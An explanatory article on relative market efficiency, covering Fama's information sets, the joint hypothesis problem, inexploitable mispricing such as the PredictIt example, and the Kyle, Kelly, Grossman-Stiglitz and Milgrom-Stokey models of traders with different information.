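# Relative market efficiency: why whether a market is efficient depends on the observer's information

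## What it means for a market to be efficient relative to someone

In financial economics, a market is efficient when its prices already reflect the information relevant to the assets' value. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed in 1900 that a speculator should on average expect neither profit nor loss, and Paul Samuelson and Eugene Fama gave the idea its modern form in the 1960s and 1970s. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that real markets, especially big stock markets, are close to efficient. If this is true, someone who reads company reports to look for underpriced shares will usually find that the price has already moved.

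Relative market efficiency is the view that calling a market efficient is incomplete until somebody names an observer. A price can be as good as possible from one person's point of view and a mistake from another's, because the second person knows more or reasons better from the same facts. Similarly, whether a town is far away depends on where the traveller is. An observer's information set is everything the observer knows when judging a price. A price is efficient relative to an observer who cannot predict its average change beyond the normal reward for waiting and bearing risk.

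### A share worth 100 or nothing

Suppose a small company's only drug is in a clinical trial. A share in the company is worth 100 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails. The company will announce the result tomorrow, and today the share trades at 50.

A member of the public who has followed the news puts the chance of success at 50%. For her, the share is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 on average, which is the price. She knows the price will move by 50 tomorrow, but she thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely, so the average change she predicts is zero.

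An analyst has the same published data from the earlier stages of the trial but reads them better. He puts the chance of success at 60%, so he expects the share to be worth 60 on average. He predicts an average gain of 10 on each share he buys, although he also expects to lose his whole stake four times in ten. A technician in the laboratory has seen the result. She knows whether the share will be at 100 or 0 tomorrow, so she can predict whether it will rise or fall by 50. The price of 50 is efficient relative to the member of the public, but not relative to the analyst or the technician.

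Believing that a price is wrong is not the same as being able to predict better than it, since someone might put a drug's chance of success at 60% out of mere optimism. The difference shows up over many cases. Suppose the analyst says 60% for many drugs whose shares trade at 50. If about 60% of those drugs succeed, he could see something that the price didn't reflect. If half succeed, the price was efficient relative to him and he was wrong about his ability. The test needs many drugs because a few could succeed by luck. If every drug had an even chance, six or more out of ten would succeed 38% of the time, while sixty or more out of a hundred would succeed about 3% of the time.

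People often confuse the likely direction of a price with its average change. Suppose a second drug had such good early results that everyone correctly puts its chances at 90%, and the share trades at 90. The share will probably go up tomorrow, but it will rise by only 10 if the drug succeeds and fall by 90 if it fails, so the average change is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. An investor who buys every such share will be right nine times in ten and will make nothing on average. Conversely, if a share trades at 10 and an observer knows that the drug's true chance is 15%, the share will most likely become worthless, but buying it still earns 0.15 × 90 − 0.85 × 10 = 5 on average.

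The normal reward matters once the announcement is further off. If the result is a year away and investors want 5% a year for holding such a share, they will pay only about 47.6 for one they expect to be worth 50 on average. Anyone can then predict an average rise of about 2.4 without having found a mistake in the price. Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* makes the same point about the "fair game" model of prices, which allows for an expected rise because investors who dislike risk need to be paid for bearing it. The normal reward can even be negative. People may accept a small expected loss to hold an asset that tends to rise when everything else falls, because it acts as insurance.

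### Fama's three information sets

Most later writers start from the definition in Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), a review of the research up to then. It calls a market efficient if prices always "fully reflect" available information. Fama immediately conceded that this was too general to test. *A Theory of Market Efficiency* (2017), a mathematical paper aimed at replacing the definition, lists what the definition leaves open: which information counts as available, how the information spreads, and how to measure a shortfall in efficiency.

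Fama's own repair was to write the information into the formula. Let Φ stand for some set of information that people could have today, let r be the return on a share over the next period, and let E(r | Φ) be the normal return on that share, the one that investors in equilibrium require given Φ. The surprise is z = r − E(r | Φ), and the market is efficient with respect to Φ if

E(z | Φ) = 0.

In words, nobody who uses only the information in Φ can predict the average surprise, so no trading rule built from Φ alone can be expected to earn more than the normal return. The condition concerns only averages. Fama reported, for example, that large daily price changes tended to follow other large ones, but in a direction nobody could predict. An observer may therefore expect a large price change tomorrow, and the price can still be efficient relative to that observer.

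The definition therefore already left open whose information was meant. Fama specified the information in three ways, developing a distinction that he credited to Harry Roberts. In weak-form tests, Φ contains only past prices. In semi-strong-form tests, it contains everything that is obviously public, such as earnings announcements and stock splits. Strong-form tests examine whether any group has private access to information that matters for the price. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, think that textbooks make too much of this list and that the main achievement of Fama's essay was to show how one simple idea could organise a mass of empirical work. But the list matters a good deal for the relative view, because it allows the same price to be efficient with respect to one set of information and inefficient with respect to another.

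In the drug company example, the semi-strong test is harder to apply than the other two. A chart reader who knows only the history of the share price can predict nothing, so the market passes the weak-form test. The technician can predict a great deal, so it fails the strong-form test. The analyst used only public data, which suggests that the market fails the semi-strong test. But the member of the public had access to the same data and could predict nothing. The difficulty arises because the symbol Φ specifies the data but not who is interpreting it.

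Fama noticed the difficulty when he discussed mutual funds. A fund might do well because it had private information or because it understood public information better, and its returns would look the same either way. He therefore denied that studies of fund performance were strictly strong-form tests. In a preliminary draft, *A Critique of the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Berk (2008) complained that the profession had since ignored the second possibility almost entirely. If the hypothesis assumes rational expectations, then two investors with the same information must agree about the distribution of returns, and someone like the analyst cannot exist. Berk thought this was backwards. He argued that insider-trading law keeps traders' information fairly similar, so most of the interesting differences between them should lie in how they use it.

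### Costs, disclosure and method

Later definitions filled in what Fama's left out. In 1978, Michael Jensen defined a market as efficient with respect to an information set if nobody can make economic profits by trading on that set, with economic profits meaning "risk adjusted returns net of all costs". This changed the test from whether traders can predict prices to whether they can profit by doing so. Fama had already reviewed evidence of a market that was slightly predictable but still efficient by Jensen's definition. Daily share prices had a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction, and simple trading rules could detect it, but the rules required so many trades that even the minimum fees paid by traders on the exchange floor would have wiped out the gain.

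Burton Malkiel's 1992 definition, which Franzoni (2026) quotes to his students in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, adds a thought experiment in which some information is revealed to every participant. The market is efficient with respect to that information if prices would not change. If someone published the technician's result, the share price would go straight to 100 or 0, so the market is inefficient with respect to what she knows. Malkiel inferred that nobody can profit from information when the market is efficient with respect to it. Franzoni considers the thought experiment useful but not directly testable, and treats the impossibility of abnormal profit as the part researchers can test.

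The analyst is a counterexample here too. Revealing the trial data to every participant would not change the price, because they all have the data already. The market passes the thought experiment, yet the analyst keeps making money from the same data. A convincing account of his reasoning, however, would move the price. The inference from "revealing it changes nothing" to "nobody can profit from it" holds only among people who draw the same conclusions from the same facts.

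Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger closed this gap. Under their definition, which appears in Timmermann and Granger (2004), in *Efficient market hypothesis and forecasting*, and which Frahm (2013), in *Pricing and Valuation under the Real-World Measure*, sets beside Jensen's, a market is efficient with respect to three things together:

- an information set, the data that a forecaster can use;
- a set of forecasting models, the ways of turning those data into a prediction;
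- a set of search technologies, the ways of choosing one model out of the many.

A market is efficient with respect to that combination if nobody can make economic profits with signals produced from it. This definition captures the difference between the analyst and the member of the public. They have the same data, but the analyst has a better model or a better method of finding one. *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* (2025) reads the definition as efficiency relative to the forecasting model that traders use. Computer scientists have taken this idea further. For instance, *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) grades markets by the most powerful class of computing machine that still cannot beat them.

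Efficiency also depends on the date, because only the models and search methods that existed at the time count. In the abstract of an earlier working paper, *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, Timmermann and Granger (2002) stressed that a test of efficiency has to find profits available in real time, and that a stable pattern will disappear once enough investors discover and trade on it. A method that would have beaten the market in 1985 may now be standard and earn nothing.

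In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, suggested that "relative efficiency" might be a better name for the concept, though he claimed no new economics. In his phrasing, an efficient market is one whose average price movement you cannot predict, so you are assessing the market against your own intelligence. This treats an observer's data, models and search methods together. He wanted the name because people hear "efficient" as praise of the price in itself, whereas no economist means to deny that a superintelligence (a hypothetical system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive work) might foresee price trends that no fund manager can. The idea also applies to agents. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong.

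Finance textbooks already use "relative efficiency" to mean the efficiency of one market compared with another under the same test, such as shares in large companies against shares in small ones, or a futures market against the market in the underlying goods. Yudkowsky's sense compares different observers of the same price. The textbook sense suits people who think of efficiency as a matter of degree, as *A Theory of Market Efficiency* does when it tries to measure how inefficient a market is. The two senses are compatible, and one can sensibly ask whether the analyst would find more mistakes among small drug companies than among large ones. But "this market is relatively efficient" can mean either thing, so "relative efficiency" here always means efficiency relative to an observer.

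### The joint hypothesis problem

Every definition so far depends on a normal return, which nobody can observe. Suppose everyone agrees that the drug has a 50% chance of success, and the share trades at 45. Buyers gain 5 on average, or about 11%. Two economists with the same prices and results can still disagree about whether 45 is the right price. One argues that the outcome of a single trial is unrelated to the rest of the economy and would barely affect an investor with hundreds of different shares. On this model, investors are due no reward for the risk, so the price is too low. The other argues that the price is right because investors demand an 11% return for bearing the risk of a bad trial.

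The joint hypothesis problem is that any test of whether a market is efficient also tests a model of normal returns, so when the test fails, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong. Franzoni calls this a permanent constraint on the subject. He thinks it prolongs the dispute between rational and behavioural finance, in which the first camp attributes each odd pattern in returns to a missing risk factor and the second attributes it to investor error.

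Berk argued that what is called a joint test of market efficiency and a model of expected returns tests only the model. The economist uses the model to calculate expected returns, then checks whether the rest of the actual returns is predictable. If it is, the model is wrong, whatever investors believed. If it is not, the model is right, but investors may still have formed their expectations incorrectly. His example is a market in which each period's return is exactly the reverse of the last one. A model that stated this rule would fit perfectly and leave nothing to predict, "but nobody would call such a market efficient".

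This problem is serious over long periods, when a small error about the normal return compounds into a large one, but it hardly matters over a day. Franzoni puts the average daily return on the stock market at about 0.04%, which is 0.02 on a share priced at 50. The analyst's edge on the eve of the announcement is 10, and no plausible argument about risk could account for a difference that large. This is why Franzoni regards short studies around the release of public news as the cleanest tests available.

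We can also avoid the normal return altogether. Frahm calls a market "sensitive" to a flow of information if adding that information to the history of prices does not change your forecast of future prices. The technician's knowledge completely changes the forecast for tomorrow, so the market is not sensitive to it, and we can show this without any theory of risk. Because this test only compares forecasts with and without the extra information, we can't use it to judge whether the price was fair to begin with. That is a small loss for a relative definition, which is meant to compare observers.

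### Knowing better without being able to profit

Suppose the technician has seen the trial fail. To profit from that, she would have to sell the share short, which means borrowing it, selling it at 50 and buying it back once it is worthless. If nobody will lend her the share, she can't profit from knowing the price is wrong, and she can't correct the price by trading. A market is inexploitable when nobody can profit from a predictable error in its prices, even if the error exists.

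Houses are Yudkowsky's main example. He imagines a town in which 10,000 houses come up for sale. Some 20,000 buyers are convinced that prices can only rise, while 10,000 professional investors can see that the local shale-oil business may collapse and take house prices with it. The optimists bid against one another until half of them drop out. The professionals can refuse to buy, and that is all they can do, since there is no way to borrow a particular house and sell it to one of the optimists. The price stays too high. Relative to the professionals it is inefficient, and they cannot exploit it. (An owner who agrees with them can sell up, but only once.)

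Houses can stay overpriced, but one priced far below its future value will not stay cheap for long, because any of those investors could buy it. Yudkowsky concluded from this that in a market where people can buy freely but cannot sell short, an outsider should expect to find many overpriced goods and few bargains. Small bargains may also survive, because buying one is profitable only if the discount exceeds the cost of buying, keeping and reselling the house, which is much higher than the cost of trading a share.

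His second example was Color Labs, a photo-sharing startup that raised $41 million, including $20 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia. Commenters on the forum Hacker News predicted it would fail, and the team later went to Apple for $7 million. The commenters had no way to profit, since nobody can sell startup shares short. But their correct prediction is weak evidence that they had found a mispriced asset, because most startups fail and venture investors pay for a small chance of a very large success. Someone who predicts failure every time will usually be right about the direction, like the investor with the shares at 90, but may know nothing about the average payoff.

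The clearest case comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A price of 60 cents for a contract that pays one dollar implies a probability of 60%. At one point in the 2016 American presidential campaign, Hillary Clinton's chance of winning was 60% on PredictIt, which was open to Americans, and 80% on Betfair, a larger international exchange. Someone able to trade on both could have bought Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump at 20 cents on Betfair, paying 80 cents to collect a dollar whoever won, a return of 25% at almost no risk.

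American law restricted betting abroad, which kept most people from doing this. They could still buy Clinton contracts on PredictIt and trust Betfair's odds. PredictIt capped each position at $850 and took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. Yudkowsky, who looked into the trade, would also have owed income tax of 28% federal and 9.3% state. He put the expected gain at not much more than $30, which is about right. The full $850 bought about 1,417 contracts. If Clinton's true chance of winning was 80%, the bet would gain $283 on average before fees and tax. After fees, and tax on winnings with no deduction for a loss, the expected gain would be about $31, with a one-in-five chance of losing the $850.

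The PredictIt price was thus inefficient relative to anyone who had seen Betfair's price and had reason to trust it more. By Jensen's definition, which counts profits net of all costs, it was very nearly efficient relative to the same people. It is therefore useful to have two words, "efficient" for what an observer can predict and "inexploitable" for what an observer can profit from after costs. Clinton's loss doesn't show which of the two prices was better, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five.

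### The absolute reading and the charge of emptiness

Many economists would resist the idea that efficiency depends on the observer. On the absolute reading, a market is inefficient if anybody can make better price forecasts than those implied by its current prices. Fama came close to this view in 1970, when he wrote that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them "can consistently make better evaluations of available information than are implicit in market prices". The textbook chapter *Market Efficiency* concludes that no group of investors should be able to consistently beat an efficient market using a common strategy. By this standard, the market in the drug company's shares is inefficient even if only the analyst can make better forecasts.

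A serious reason to want such a standard is that capital markets are meant to give accurate signals about where money should go, as Fama wrote at the start of his review. If the trial has failed and the share still trades at 50, the company can raise money that it ought not to get, and the harm is no smaller because the member of the public could not have known. Judging how well a market guides investment therefore means measuring how far its prices are from the best possible estimate, regardless of what particular observers know.

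No market's prices can reflect all information, because someone always has it first, like the person in the laboratory who sees a result before anyone else. According to a computer science abstract from University College London, reprinted by The Evidence-Based Investor, the word "fully" in "fully reflects" is so exacting that the efficient market hypothesis is almost certainly false. Fama agreed about the strong form. He called it an extreme hypothesis that nobody should expect to hold literally, and proposed keeping it as a benchmark. He then asked how far down the investment community departures from it reached, whether only to company insiders and exchange specialists or also to fund managers and ordinary investors. He was already treating efficiency as relative to the investor, and he did so again when he concluded that the model was a good approximation "for the purposes of most investors".

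The opposite objection to the relative reading is that it makes the hypothesis impossible to refute. For any price, one can find an observer ignorant enough for it to be efficient relative to them. Someone who knows nothing about the drug except the share price will take 50 as the best guess, and would have taken 20 or 80 just as readily. If a clever investor beats the market, the defender of efficiency replies that it was never efficient relative to *him*. Since the hypothesis can be defended like this against every possible observation, we learn nothing about markets from it.

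The statement that markets are efficient relative to someone is too vague to test until it specifies who that person is. For example, one could claim that the share prices of drug companies on the eve of trial results are efficient relative to an analyst who has the published data, uses a stated method and pays ordinary commissions. We could test this claim by collecting a few hundred such announcements, recording the method's forecasts in advance and checking whether trading on them earns more than the normal return. The claim could easily turn out to be false. Franzoni states the general version as the hypothesis that the expected abnormal return is zero given the information at time t, and he makes the choice of that information part of the test.

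Berk's objections are stronger here. A trader who has found a profitable method will keep it secret, because publishing it would end the profits. Researchers can therefore show that a thousand known methods fail without learning anything about the one that works. Looking back does not fully solve this, because a search through enough old data will always find some rule that would have made money. Once a real opportunity and an accidental pattern have both stopped working, they look the same. Berk concluded that the only way to tell them apart is to check whether the people using a strategy knew about it at the time and made money from it, so the test depends on what particular people knew at a particular time.

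Hindsight can also make a market look inefficient. Franzoni gives the case of a company whose dividends vary around an average that investors don't know and have to estimate as they go along. A few years of unusually high dividends raise their estimate, and the price with it. When dividends return to normal, the price falls back. A researcher who has the whole record will find that high prices predicted low returns, and may conclude that investors were foolish. But the investors used all the information they had, so the price was efficient relative to them, even though it was inefficient relative to the researcher, who also had the later data.

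So a test has to establish what someone knew at the time, and the two usual methods have different limitations. The first is to measure the profits of professional investors. They traded real money, but the researcher cannot see what information they used, and poor results may reflect either a lack of skill or efficient prices. The second is to calculate what a hypothetical trading strategy would have earned using only specified information. The researcher then knows the information set, but needs a model of risk and a fair estimate of trading costs, and cannot be sure that anyone at the time would have thought of the strategy.

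## Models in which traders have different information

The modeller decides what the traders in a mathematical model know, so nobody has to find it out. This makes models the easiest place to see that the same price can be efficient relative to one trader's information and inefficient relative to another's. Models also show how much better information is worth, who pays for it, and when it is worth nothing.

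### The martingale condition

Leave aside the normal reward for waiting and bearing risk. A price is then efficient relative to an observer with information set Φ if

E[next price | Φ] = today's price.

A price series with this property is a martingale with respect to Φ. This is Fama's condition with the normal return set to zero, which simplifies the arithmetic. The arguments below also hold with the normal return included.

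Suppose one observer knows everything that another knows, and more besides. If the price meets the condition for the better-informed observer, it also meets it for the other, provided that the other can see the price. This is because the less informed observer's best forecast is an average of the forecasts that the better-informed one might be making. If those forecasts always equal the price, the average equals the price too. In symbols, if G is the larger information set and H the smaller,

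E[next price | H] = E[ E[next price | G] | H ] = E[today's price | H] = today's price.

The last step requires H to include the price. Someone who hasn't seen the price can't make a forecast that always matches it, although he still can't predict which way it will move on average.

A price that meets the condition for one observer may not meet it for another who knows more. In the example of the drug company, the price of 50 met the condition for the member of the public but not for the technician, who also knew the result of the trial.

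Two traders often each know something the other doesn't. Suppose a share will be worth 100 if two secret coin flips match and 0 if they differ, and that it trades at 50. A trader who has seen only one of the flips still thinks the share is worth 50 on average, but two traders who have seen different flips could work out its exact value by talking to each other. A price can therefore be efficient relative to each trader's information and inefficient relative to their combined information. *Differential Beliefs in Financial Markets Under Information Constraints* (2025) compares a hypothetical market whose price uses all the information there is with an actual market in which each trader has only part of it. The hypothetical market is efficient with respect to every smaller information set, while the actual market can be inefficient even with respect to a set that includes everything its traders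 know.

Duffie and Huang (1985), in *Multiperiod Security Markets with Differential Information*, studied markets with no free lunches, where, roughly, no trade offers a gain without cost or risk. They proved that if two traders with rational expectations can both trade on an event in such a market, the better-informed trader must learn its outcome at the same time as the other. Otherwise she could buy a contract for less than she knew it would pay. But some people do learn outcomes early, so a realistic model needs something that limits their gains.

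### An insider, noise traders and a market maker

In Kyle's (1985) model in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, the limit comes from price impact, the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price against them. An insider knows exactly what a share will turn out to be worth, while noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its worth. A market maker sets the price and takes the other side of everyone's orders. He sees only the total of those orders, so he can't tell how much of it came from the insider.

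Suppose everyone knows that the value of the share follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The noise traders' combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, and a negative order means selling. Trading then happens in three steps:

1. The insider sees the value v and chooses her order x. She doesn't know the noise traders' order u.
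2. The market maker sees the total, x + u, but neither part of it.
3. He sets the price at the average value of the share given that total. Competition with other market makers keeps his average profit at zero.

A large total might mean that the insider is buying, so the market maker should charge more for it. Suppose he raises the price by λ for each share of net buying, which makes the price 100 + λ(x + u). The insider expects the noise traders' order to be zero on average, so her expected profit is

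(v − 100 − λx) × x.

The bracket is her profit per share, which shrinks as she buys more. Her total profit is largest when x = (v − 100) / 2λ, half the order that would push the expected price to v.

The market maker has to choose λ so that the price really is his best estimate. If the insider orders β shares for every unit by which v exceeds 100, the standard formula for estimating one normal variable from another gives

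λ = (β × 10²) / (β² × 10² + 1,000²).

The insider chooses β = 1/(2λ). Both equations hold when β = 100 and λ = 0.005, so net buying of 200 shares raises the price by 1. Kyle proved that this is the only equilibrium in which the insider and the market maker both follow linear rules.

If the true value is 110, the insider buys 100 × 10 = 1,000 shares. The expected price is 100 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 105, so she expects to make 5 on each share, or 5,000 in total. Buying either 500 or 1,500 shares would earn her only 3,750 on average, and buying 2,000 would push the expected price to 110 and earn her nothing on average. If the noise traders buy more than 1,000 shares, which they do about 16% of the time, the price rises above 110 and she loses money even though she knows the share's true value.

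The price is efficient relative to the market maker, since he set it at his best estimate. It is also efficient relative to anyone who sees only the price, because that person can work out the total order from it but knows nothing more than the market maker does. But it is inefficient relative to the insider, who can predict an average rise of 5 when the value becomes public. The orders only halve the market maker's variance for the share's value, from 10² = 100 to 50, which lowers his standard deviation from 10 to about 7.1.

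Averaged over all the values that the share might have, the insider makes 5,000 at the noise traders' expense, and the market maker breaks even. If there were twice as much noise trading, price impact would halve, and she would trade twice as many shares for twice the profit, but the price would be exactly as informative as before. With hardly any noise trading to hide her orders, her profit would be close to zero.

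Kyle then let trading continue throughout a day. The insider now has a reason to be patient, since each purchase makes her later ones more expensive. With continuous trading, her average profit doubles to 10,000, and the price reaches the true value by the close. If that value is 110, she expects the price to climb steadily from 100, reaching 105 on average halfway through the day. To the market makers, however, "price fluctuations appear to have no drift". Someone who studied only the price history of many such days would also see no drift, and the series would pass every test for a random walk, even though the insider knew each day where the price would end.

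The 5,000 is not an estimate of what real insiders make, because Kyle assumes that the insider has no rival who might use the same news first, and that market makers know how much noise trading to expect and how uncertain the value is. Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *Kyle Meets Friedman* (2025), for example, the informed investor gets a new signal in every period, and the market may find out how much she traded.

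### What a better forecast is worth

The insider's profit depends as much on how many noise traders she can hide among as on her information. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found a measure of a bettor's information that applies when bets are too small to move the price. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet at the original odds. The teams are equally matched, so he can bet at even money, winning or losing the amount he stakes.

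If the wire never made mistakes, the gambler would bet everything each time and double his money every game. If the wire is right only 60% of the time, betting everything still gives him the highest average wealth, which grows by 20% per bet, but that average comes from a tiny number of very lucky gamblers. A gambler who bets everything loses it all the first time the wire is wrong, and his chance of surviving ten bets is about 0.6%.

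Kelly asked instead which stake would make wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler bets a fraction f of his wealth, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Measured in doublings per bet, his growth rate is

G = 0.6 × log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 × log₂(1 − f).

G is largest when f equals the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so he should stake 20% of his wealth on each bet. G is then about 0.029, which means his wealth grows by about 2.0% per bet and doubles roughly every 34 bets. If he staked 40% each time, his wealth would shrink by about 0.2% per bet, even though he would be right just as often.

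Small advantages are worth little by this measure. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time has half the advantage of one who is right 60% of the time, but a best growth rate of only about 0.5% per bet, a quarter as much. The analyst in the drug example, who correctly saw a 60% chance where the price implied 50%, could grow his wealth at 2.0% per trial if he found a long series of such cases and traded too little to move the prices.

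Kelly used logarithms in his betting rule because wealth multiplies from one bet to the next, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies. He denied that the rule was a claim about how much gamblers enjoy money, though people often read it that way. He proved that a gambler who bets the best fixed fraction of his wealth will eventually get ahead of anyone using a different fraction and stay ahead. The rule depends on being able to reinvest. Kelly wrote that if a gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and he can't bet his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return.

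The figure 0.029 is also an amount of information. Before the wire brings its message, the result of an even game carries one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin flip. After a message that is right 60% of the time, 0.971 bits remain. The difference, 0.029 bits, is the mutual information between the message and the result. In general, if X is the outcome and Y is the message,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

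where H(X) is the uncertainty about the outcome beforehand and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left after the message.

Kelly showed that this holds for races with any number of runners. If the bookmaker takes no cut, a message raises the gambler's best growth rate by exactly the mutual information, even if the odds were already wrong. He also showed that the best growth rate is zero when the odds match the gambler's own correct probabilities and positive when they don't. Relative efficiency therefore has an exact meaning in a betting market where the bookmaker takes no cut. The odds are efficient relative to a gambler if and only if that gambler's best growth rate is zero.

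Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, proved that a series of messages can't raise a share investor's best growth rate by more than the mutual information between the messages and price changes, counting only messages that have arrived by the time of each decision. In a horse race, where there is a separate bet on every outcome, the investor can gain the full amount. In a share market, some information may be impossible to use. Suppose an investor must keep all her money in shares, and tomorrow either every share will double or every share will halve. Knowing which will happen doesn't help her, because every portfolio has the same return.

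The value of a message also depends on what its recipient already knows. Permuter and colleagues gave a formula for a series of races between two horses in which a winner tends to win again. Suppose last week's winner has a 90% chance of winning this week, and a tipster is right 60% of the time. By the formula, the tip is worth about 0.011 bits to a gambler who knows last week's result. An equally accurate tip would be worth about 0.029 bits if each horse had an even chance in every race.

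Kelly thought that his "channel" could stand for all the inside information available to an investor, and *A mathematical study of the excess growth rate* (2025) credits his work with leading to the theory of portfolios that grow as fast as possible. But the measure applies only while betting doesn't change the odds. Kelly saw that it eventually would, because people who notice generous odds bet on them until the odds come down, and he expected something similar in stock markets. If they bet until the odds were completely fair, anyone paying for the wire would be wasting money.

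### Why costly information must earn a return

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that markets can't be perfectly efficient if research is costly. If prices revealed everything that researchers found, an investor who did no research could do as well as one who did, just by looking at the price. Everyone would therefore stop paying for research. But then prices would reveal nothing, and someone could profit by starting again. Neither situation can last, so if research costs money and is worth doing at all, prices must leave some reward for the people who do it.

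In their model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one. They can pay a fixed cost for news about part of the risky asset's return, and the rest is unpredictable. Traders who have paid buy more when the news is good, which raises the price. The others know this and try to infer the news from the price. However, the supply of the asset also varies at random and they can't see it, so they can't tell whether a high price means good news or a small supply. The random supply obscures the news in the price, as noise traders do in Kyle's model.

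As more traders pay for the news, the price follows it more closely, and there is less to gain from paying. Traders stop switching when the informed, after their costs, are just as well off as the uninformed. At that point the price reveals only part of the news, a state Grossman and Stiglitz called "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

They could calculate the result when all the random quantities are normal and a trader's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on wealth. Let c be the cost of the news, a the traders' aversion to risk, and n the variance of the news divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the variation in the news that the price reveals is

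1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

If traders would each give up about $5 to avoid an even bet of $100, a is about 0.001. If half the variance of the return is news, n = 1. With these values, the price reveals about 89% of the news when the news costs $50 and about 78% when it costs $100. At about $347 nobody buys the news, and the price reveals none of it.

The formula doesn't contain the amount of noise. More noise makes the price harder to read, so more traders buy the news, just enough to leave the price exactly as informative as before. Kyle's result is similar, but in his model one insider makes the adjustment by trading more heavily. Grossman and Stiglitz proved that without noise, their model has no equilibrium unless the news is too expensive to be worth buying.

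In the model's equilibrium, the price is efficient relative to the uninformed traders, who learn what they can from it and can predict only the normal return for bearing risk. It is inefficient relative to the informed traders, but the gain from their information only just covers what they paid for it. The market is therefore efficient with respect to that information too under Jensen's definition, which counts profits net of all costs. Grossman and Stiglitz said that they wanted to redefine market efficiency, not destroy it. In *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991), Fama accepted that prices can fully reflect all information only if information and trading cost nothing.

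The simple argument is more general than the model. Grossman and Stiglitz could verify their detailed conjectures only in their worked example, and they assumed that each trader ignores the effect of his own decisions on the price. Even if information were free, prices might not fully reveal it. In *A Simple Proof That Futures Markets Are Almost Always Informationally Inefficient*, Gale and Stiglitz (1989) showed that prices will generally combine all of the traders' private information only if everyone has one of two special attitudes to risk. Either wealth must not affect any trader's willingness to take a gamble of a given size in dollars, or it must not affect any trader's willingness to gamble a given fraction of wealth.

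### When private information leads to no trade

Two years later, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) reached a conclusion even more discouraging for informed traders, that under certain conditions nobody will be willing to trade with them. Their opening example in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* is a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and has to decide whether to speculate on it.

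Their reasoning is easiest to follow in one of their examples, retold here as a bet on the harvest. If the harvest is good, Bob pays Ann a dollar, and if it is poor, Ann pays Bob a dollar. A crop survey has five possible results, and Ann and Bob have each learned something about which one occurred.

| Survey result | How often it occurs | Chance of a good harvest | What Ann knows | What Bob knows |
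|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the result is 3. Ann knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes the chance of a good harvest two in three, so she likes the bet. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes the chance of a poor harvest two in three, so he likes it too. If they reason no further, they will agree to the bet, each expecting to win.

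But Ann should consider what she can infer from Bob's acceptance. Bob would refuse if the result were 1, because he would know that the harvest was probably good. So if Ann knows that the result is 1 or 2 and Bob accepts, it must be 2, and she will probably lose. She should therefore refuse whenever she knows that the result is 1 or 2. Similarly, Ann would refuse if the result were 5. So if Bob knows that it is 4 or 5 and Ann accepts, it must be 4, and he will probably lose. He should therefore refuse too.

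In the actual case, Ann knows that the result is 3 or 4. If it were 4, Bob would refuse, so if he accepts, it must be 3, and the bet is a coin flip. Bob can work out the same thing. If they dislike risk even slightly, both will decline.

Milgrom and Stokey proved that this happens in any kind of market under four conditions:

- Before anyone receives private information, the traders have already made every exchange that could benefit some of them without harming others, for example to share out risks.
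- They agree about how to interpret information.
- None of them enjoys risk.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone involved wants it. Each of them knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Private information then gives them no reason to trade. The only trades they might make would leave all of them exactly as well off as before, and if they all dislike risk, they won't trade at all. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. According to *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, David Kreps in 1977 and Jean Tirole in 1982 proved versions of it for traders who don't mind risk.

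Prices can still change. Milgrom and Stokey showed that when the market reopens after traders have received their information, there is always an equilibrium in which the price change reveals everything they collectively know. Even in equilibria where prices reveal less, a trader who has seen the price change learns nothing more from his own private information. The price is then efficient relative to every trader, although nobody has traded. Earlier economists had argued that someone with private news could profit because his trades would be too small to affect the price. Milgrom and Stokey replied that a trader with new information "is never 'small'", since any attempt to use the information will cause the price to reflect it.

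Exact knowledge of a share's value earns Kyle's insider 5,000 on average, and Grossman and Stiglitz's informed traders also get a return, but such knowledge would earn the insider nothing in Milgrom and Stokey's market. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether anyone has a reason to trade other than private information. Milgrom and Stokey's traders have already made every exchange they need, so an offer to trade can only mean that somebody expects to win at somebody else's expense. Kyle's model has noise traders, and Grossman and Stiglitz's has a random supply that the market must absorb. In those two models, a buyer can't be sure whether a seller knows that the price is too high or simply needs to sell.

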